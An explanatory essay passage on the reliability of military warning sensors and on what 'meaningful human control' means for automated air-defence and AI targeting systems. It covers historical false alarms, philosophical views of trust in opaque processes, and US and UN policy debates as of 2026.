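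Sonar tests have proved hard to carry out in crowded waters, where operators most need help. DOT&E reported that poor weather and a shortage of submarines prevented a test among many ships three times in the 2017 financial year. The navy scheduled a similar test of a later version of the system in 2022 but cancelled it when the submarine was needed for a more urgent task, according to DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* (2022). By then the navy had been installing that version since November 2020 and the previous one since August 2019, but DOT&E still did not have enough data for even a preliminary assessment of either.

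Frequent updates give crews improvements early but leave less time for testing. DOT&E found that test results for the 2009 version came too late to influence the 2011 version. GAO describes a similar problem with whole vessels and warns that sailors may first learn a new vessel's limits during training or even on its first deployment.

### When two sensors fail together

Independent sensors can provide assurance that trials of a single sensor can't. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent:

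chance that both fail = 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as a power cut or a mistake in shared software:

chance that both fail = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 1 in 10,000

The shared cause makes joint failure about a hundred times as likely and accounts for more than 99% of joint failures. Halving the failures each sensor has on its own would reduce joint failures by less than 1%. A third sensor would hardly help either if the same cause disabled it. But if the engineers reduced the shared portion of each sensor's failures from a tenth to a hundredth, the two sensors would fail together only about once in 91,000 cases.

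Testing alone can rarely establish how often two sensors fail together. To show that this happens less than once in 10,000 cases, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a joint failure. In practice, they have to examine how the sensors work and check whether both depend on the same clock, cable or computer, or could be misled by the same physical effect. This method can miss shared causes that nobody thinks of.

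### The moon over Thule

In 1960 the United States opened the first of its missile-warning radar stations at Thule in Greenland. Its four antennas, each larger than a football field, swept two fans of radio energy over the Arctic, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees above it. A missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and computers would use the measurements to estimate where it would land.

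On 5 October, days after the station had begun limited operation, the rising moon caused the display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado to show the highest level of alarm. An echo from the limit of the radar's range, about 4,600 km, returns in 31 milliseconds, but the moon's echo takes about 2.6 seconds. Equipment that timed the moon's echo from the latest pulse would have placed the moon within missile range.

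Ray writes that no predictions of impact followed, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. He says the moon entered the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. A missile 3,000 km away and climbing at 2 km per second would cover the same angle in about a minute and a half. That difference may be why the computer predicted no impacts, although Ray doesn't give a reason. Wainstein and colleagues mention echoes in only one fan, but agree that NORAD and the bomber command both dismissed the alarm.

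Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives a more dramatic version of the story, in which the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. Neither official account gives a percentage. If the system did produce one, it could have reflected only the sources of echoes that its designers had considered. Ray's summary of the 1957 requirement mentions false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but not from the moon.

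After engineers filtered out the moon's echoes, vehicles near the antennas and the signal generators that technicians used to maintain the receivers caused more false alarms. These appeared in only one fan, and NORAD's staff did not overreact. Satellites then set off alarms in both fans, at Thule and at a second station in Alaska, until engineers installed another filter in July 1961. Comparing the two fans was a good way to rule out electrical interference, but it could not rule out a real object in the sky that wasn't a missile, because such an object would cross both fans of any radar of this design.

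### Requiring satellites and radar to agree

In 1971, the United States began operating satellites that gave it a second kind of evidence of a missile launch. Their infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket engine, while radar detects the missile itself. Glare from the sun may produce a false launch signal in an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a missile's radar echo. Wainstein and colleagues list the ability to confirm or contradict other sensors among the satellites' attractions.

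Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, describes the practice as it stood in 2011 under an instruction that the military may since have replaced. It is called "dual phenomenology", meaning detection by two different physical effects, infrared and radar. Similarly, according to a Department of the Air Force directive, neither satellite nor radar data alone can provide unambiguous strategic warning.

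A commander who waits for two kinds of sensor to agree may miss some missiles and will have less warning of others. If each kind independently detects 99% of missiles, both will detect the same missile only about 98% of the time. Early estimates gave about 27 minutes of warning from satellites and 15 from radar, so waiting for radar confirmation would lose about 12 minutes. The second kind of sensor may also not cover the area the missile comes from. Under the 2011 instruction, a type of sensor was rated "green" once it covered 75% of the area from which a threat might come, so up to a quarter of that area could be without it.

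Two good sensors also don't help if one computer garbles the reports from both. On 9 November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack somehow reached NORAD's live warning display. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but there was no money for one. In June 1980, a faulty chip worth 46 cents changed zeros to twos in routine messages, which showed 2 and later 200 incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines.

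Both times, people checked the sensors directly and found no sign of an attack. This check worked because it bypassed the faulty computer. Accounts differ on how close the 1979 alarm came to the president. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that the national security adviser was a minute from telephoning him. NORAD officers told a senator that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

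American forces accept weaker confirmation for shorter-range missiles aimed at troops overseas. Under the instruction Hayes quotes, the fastest possible report takes priority over an unambiguous one, even though more reports will be false. This is sensible where the usual response is to take cover, since a needless trip to a shelter does little harm. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release such a report, such as pressing the button twice. This guards against accidental release but not against misjudgement, because the same person takes both actions. In a crisis, the site commander may drop the requirement.

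## Whether a person who cannot check the reading is in control

Making an operator press a button twice guarantees that a person acts, but not that he has judged whether the warning is true. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without clearly understanding the situation, has no substantive control. Three years earlier, the British campaign group Article 36 had introduced the term "meaningful human control" for the role it thought people should keep in every attack.

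Governments have discussed the idea ever since without agreeing on what it requires. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini think the vagueness has been partly useful because it lets governments discuss how much control people should have without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins.

### The case that control has become meaningless

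Bode and Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that air-defence crews had lost meaningful control well before the debate about autonomous weapons started. They catalogued the automatic features of 28 air-defence systems and studied four systems that had brought down the wrong aircraft, including the Patriot, Aegis on *Vincennes* and the launcher near Tehran. They concluded that crews had gone from controlling these weapons to supervising software that was too fast and complicated for them to question.

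To describe the change, they use five levels of control, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| What the software does | What the person does | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Deliberates about a specific target before attacking | In the loop |
| Suggests a list of targets | Chooses from the list | In the loop |
| Selects the target | Must approve the attack | On the loop |
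| Selects the target | Can veto the attack within a limited time | On the loop |
| Selects the target and attacks | Nothing | Out of the loop |

A crew that must approve each attack has more formal control than a crew that can only veto it. Bode and Watts argue that this difference can disappear in practice, because a crew with a few seconds to decide can do little except accept the software's choice or stop it.

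More time would help only if the operator could use it to learn something. Suppose the software labels 100 tracks as hostile and 90 of them are. An operator with no other evidence who rejects 20 at random will fire, on average, at 72 hostile aircraft and 8 friendly ones. One target in ten is still friendly, the same share as if he had approved everything. A second operator has the same veto, but he also has independent evidence that helps him tell friend from enemy. If it leads him to reject 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones, he will fire at 81 hostile aircraft and 2 friendly ones.

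Bode and Watts set conditions for meaningful control. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choice and stop the attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on nearly all of these conditions. Their training had not covered the classification fault, they lacked the wider air picture, and they had learned to trust the software.

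The *Vincennes* case fits the argument less well, because the ship's officers could have read the airliner's altitude and didn't. Bode and Watts treat this as a case of too little trust in the system. They write that the instruments correctly showed the aircraft descending, but the ship's tapes show it climbing. This looks like a slip, and the corrected account still supports their point that the crew disregarded accurate information.

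Bode and Watts also make the broader claim that decades of such practice have created an unspoken norm. At least 89 countries' armed forces use air-defence systems, and if everyone treats a few seconds of supervision as adequate for these systems, negotiators may accept it for newer weapons. This is plausible but harder to establish. Governments may use a weapon because they have nothing better against ballistic missiles, without believing that its crew has enough control. Bode and Watts acknowledge that militaries changed some operating practices after the accidents, but say this never led to a fundamental reassessment.

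The main weakness in Bode and Watts's case is the lack of a comparison. They studied systems that had failed, which can't show how often crews with less automation would have shot down the wrong aircraft or let a missile through. The sonar crew of *Maddox* had no alert software and still made at least 23 false torpedo reports in one night. Bode and Watts also concede that their conditions may be impossible to meet in cases like the Patriot's. A government that applied those conditions strictly to existing weapons might have to give up some of its missile defences, leaving the people they protect more exposed to attack.

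### Control through earlier decisions

Defenders of present practice reply that people exercise most of their control before an attack begins. Engineers choose the criteria for each label, and testers measure how often the labels are wrong. Commanders write the rules of engagement, and an officer decides when to switch on an automatic mode. All these people have more time than the operator, and the testers often know what the detected objects actually were. When the Pentagon revised its policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz stressed that senior reviewers were "ultimately making the call on these systems" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

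An essay in the American defence magazine War on the Rocks goes further and calls human control an illusion that distracts from better ways to make AI safe. It argues that a person in the loop sometimes makes the result worse, as with ship defences that must react faster than anyone can. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, has not treated air defences as a problem. According to Bode and Watts, its reasons were that these systems work within tight limits against munitions and that people can override them.

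The choice of mode can matter more than anything the operator does later. The same software's hostile labels can be nearly always right during a heavy attack and mostly wrong when hostile tracks are rare. An officer who switches on automatic fire only during a heavy missile attack, and keeps friendly aircraft away, greatly reduces the danger of a wrong label without checking any tracks.

But decisions made in advance cover only the situations that somebody foresaw. A rule that treats a silent track as suspicious depends on the ship's IFF equipment working, and on *Gettysburg* it was failing. The people who write such a rule aren't at the console when the equipment fails, so they can't completely replace the operator, who has to notice the problem and change the mode. That is still more manageable than checking every label.

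The defence also depends on people doing the earlier work properly. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including software that identifies targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The survey means that outsiders can't assume careful control at the design stage merely because a policy calls for it. It doesn't show that any weapon in service went untested, because the sample was small and some projects were at an early stage.

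Spreading control over many decisions also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. After the Tornado was shot down, the British inquiry blamed no single cause and the American one found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Both findings can be fair to the individuals, but if each person controlled only one part, the families of the two dead airmen could reasonably ask who controlled the whole system.

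### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with computer simulations, whose steps scientists often can't retrace. In a 2009 paper, *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

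Because the definition refers to a particular person and time, a process can be opaque to one person and clear to another. The Patriot's criteria were opaque to the crew in the minute or less they had, but investigators could read them later. A neural network is probably essentially opaque even to the people who built it, because no human mind can follow how its millions of weights combine to produce a label.

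Humphreys's definition accurately describes the operator's position but is no guide to what he should do about it. Opacity is too common to be a reason for distrust by itself. Few radar operators could derive the threshold their detector uses, and most people who use a calculator can't explain its circuits.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) argue that a person can be justified in trusting an essentially opaque process if it is reliable. They build on Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For simulations, they identify four sources of evidence for reliability: formal checks of the software against its specification and against the world, tests of whether the result survives changes in the assumptions, the record of successes and failures, and expert judgement. The corner reflectors and replayed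 sonar recordings in the previous section provide evidence of this kind.

It is hard to decide which process has to be reliable, and in which conditions. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it has been a problem for reliabilism since long before anyone applied the theory to computers. Shaya's vehicle classifier was reliable in the scenes it had trained on and unreliable in new ones. An operator can't use either result until he knows which kind of scene he is looking at, and he often can't check that.

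Whether trust in a sonar is justified may also depend on who has seen the evidence. A tester who has read a classified report may know that the sonar is reliable in deep water and poor near the coast, while the operator may know only that the navy installed it. On Goldman's view, the operator's belief may be justified anyway, because a reliable process produced it. But he is still badly placed to notice when the ship leaves the conditions in which the sonar was tested.

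Alex John London argues on practical grounds for prioritizing accuracy over explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they still can't fully explain lithium's effect on mood. Doctors have also adopted treatments based on plausible theories about the body that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that requiring explanations can do patients a disservice if it rules out a more accurate system, and that regulators should insist on careful validation for a specific use.

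London's argument is strong where an explanation would only reassure, as the heat maps on sonar images often did, but weaker where a model's accuracy comes from the wrong evidence. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals gave those patients intensive care, so using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Researchers caught the error because they could read the model's rules. London could correctly reply that a trial of the model in its intended use would also have exposed the danger, but the trial might have done so by harming patients.

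Medicine also has evidence that air defence lacks. Thousands of patients take the same drug, and doctors can usually find out what happened to them, while a Patriot crew may face one real attack in a career. No enemy studies a drug trial to learn how to defeat the drug. Bacteria do evolve resistance, but regulators can track that over years.

Even if London or Durán and Formanek are right, they have shown only that an operator can be justified in relying on the software. A passenger can have excellent reasons to trust an airline pilot without controlling the aircraft. To be in control, a person must also be able to change what happens based on what he knows.

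Civil operators can often control their response to a reading even though they can't check it. An air traffic controller can't verify an aircraft's position to the metre, but he keeps aircraft several miles apart, so an ordinary error does no harm. A ship's officer who doubts his radar in fog can slow down. An air-defence crew has fewer safe options, because it can't undo a missile strike, and the results of waiting may be just as permanent.

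### Whether radar is a precedent for AI

For about eighty years, people have acted on radar and sonar signals they could not sense. That may not mean they can accept AI output they can't check, because radar and sonar systems combine several tasks, and the older systems that earned the most trust had advantages that learned classifiers often lack.

| Condition | Measuring position by radar | Identification by written rules | Identification by a trained network |
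|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Delay gives range, and noise theory predicts false alarms | Physics limits how an object can move, but doesn't reveal its owner | Engineers have no theory that predicts the error rate in a new place |
| Narrow task | Yes | Yes, with a fixed list of classes | Usually, but an unfamiliar object may get a familiar name |
| Ground truth | Plentiful in civil aviation | Plentiful for friendly aircraft, scarce for enemies | Equally scarce, and needed for training as well as testing |
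| Stable software | Between releases | Between releases | Between retrainings, which may be minutes apart |
| Adapting opponent | Absent in civil use, present in war | Present in war | Present in war |

Known physics makes the biggest difference, because it lets engineers extend their evidence beyond the conditions they have tested, which a test score can't do by itself. An engineer who knows the noise level and the threshold can predict how many false alarms a radar will produce before anyone switches it on. If a trial gives a different number, he knows that something is wrong. He can also predict how the range will change with a weaker transmitter or a smaller aircraft. With a network, he has only the test scores, and Shaya's results show that these may be a poor guide to how it will perform in a new place.

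Test scores are even less useful against an opponent who adapts. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of the missile approaches in a test, and all the misses come from one unusual angle. If missiles arrived from random directions, it would miss about one in a hundred. But an enemy who discovers that angle can use it for every missile, and the classifier will miss them all. Older radar has the same vulnerability, as low-flying drones and jammers have shown. However, an aircraft can't approach a radar without producing a Doppler shift, while an enemy may be able to change the surface detail a network relies on, and the designers may not know which detail that is.

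Some learned systems meet some of these conditions. A navy can freeze a network for a year and test it as it would any other release. A network that tracks airliners could have millions of known positions to learn from, a narrow task and no enemy. The precedent would apply better to that network than it ever did to the Patriot's written rules. It applies least well to a classifier retrained that morning to recognise an enemy submarine, and to general-purpose AI, which may answer so many kinds of question that no single error rate describes it.

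The precedent is also less reassuring than it first appears, because radar's long record includes the airliners shot down by *Vincennes* and near Tehran. Bode and Watts use the same history as a warning. Radar earned wide trust in areas such as air traffic control because providers compared it with known positions day after day. Anyone who cites the precedent for a new system should therefore be able to point to similar comparisons for that system.

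### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*). The Arms Control Association points out that neither version defines which levels are appropriate.

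The directive requires rigorous testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and a way to switch functions on and off. It does not require that an operator be able to check a label. Its requirements match the defenders' idea of control fairly closely.

However, the senior review that Horowitz described doesn't cover every weapon. The directive exempts supervised systems that protect a manned ship or base against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select objects and not people. Many missile defences can qualify, so the systems that Bode and Watts worry about most may not need the review that defenders cite.

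The 2023 text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews afterward, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version appeared to be public by early December, though the Pentagon could have finished one without publishing it.

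Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says a January Pentagon memo "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. This seems doubtful, because AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still quoted the requirement in June as part of the current directive. The president also ordered an update to the policy, which he probably would not have done if it no longer applied. A Senate committee voted, also in June, to put the requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

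Other Pentagon documents suggest that the operator's role will shrink. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting manual, approved in April, that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, and future wars that may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, since the manual is partly about the future, but a person who only monitors would be on the loop in Bode and Watts's terms.

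Allied governments use different words for much the same idea. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase makes clear whether an operator meets the standard by approving a label they can't check.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 it again urged governments to ban those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Its detailed recommendations, from 2021, would limit the remaining weapons to certain targets, places and periods, and require that people can supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off. A ship's missile defence could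 probably meet these limits in the open ocean, but much less easily beside a busy airport.

Under the 2021 recommendations, a weapon is unpredictable if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. This standard is stricter than Durán and Formanek's, which a good record of reliability could meet without an explanation. A treaty that used the recommendations' wording might therefore ban some weapons built around neural networks, depending on what governments accepted as an explanation.

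Governments have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Instead, according to Anews, governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

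*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text. In the meantime, existing humanitarian law also applies to autonomous weapons. But the usual definition of these weapons covers only those that select and attack targets without human intervention, so it may leave out many systems like the Patriot. If a crew member must approve each launch, the weapon can fall outside the definition even when he cannot check the target.

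A different definition could close this gap. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Rules could then apply to the software's label as well as to the missile. The proposal concerns American policy, and the negotiators in Geneva are not obliged to adopt it.

States will have trouble agreeing on anything binding. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, and at the conference about 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, says the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them could block a treaty in 2028.
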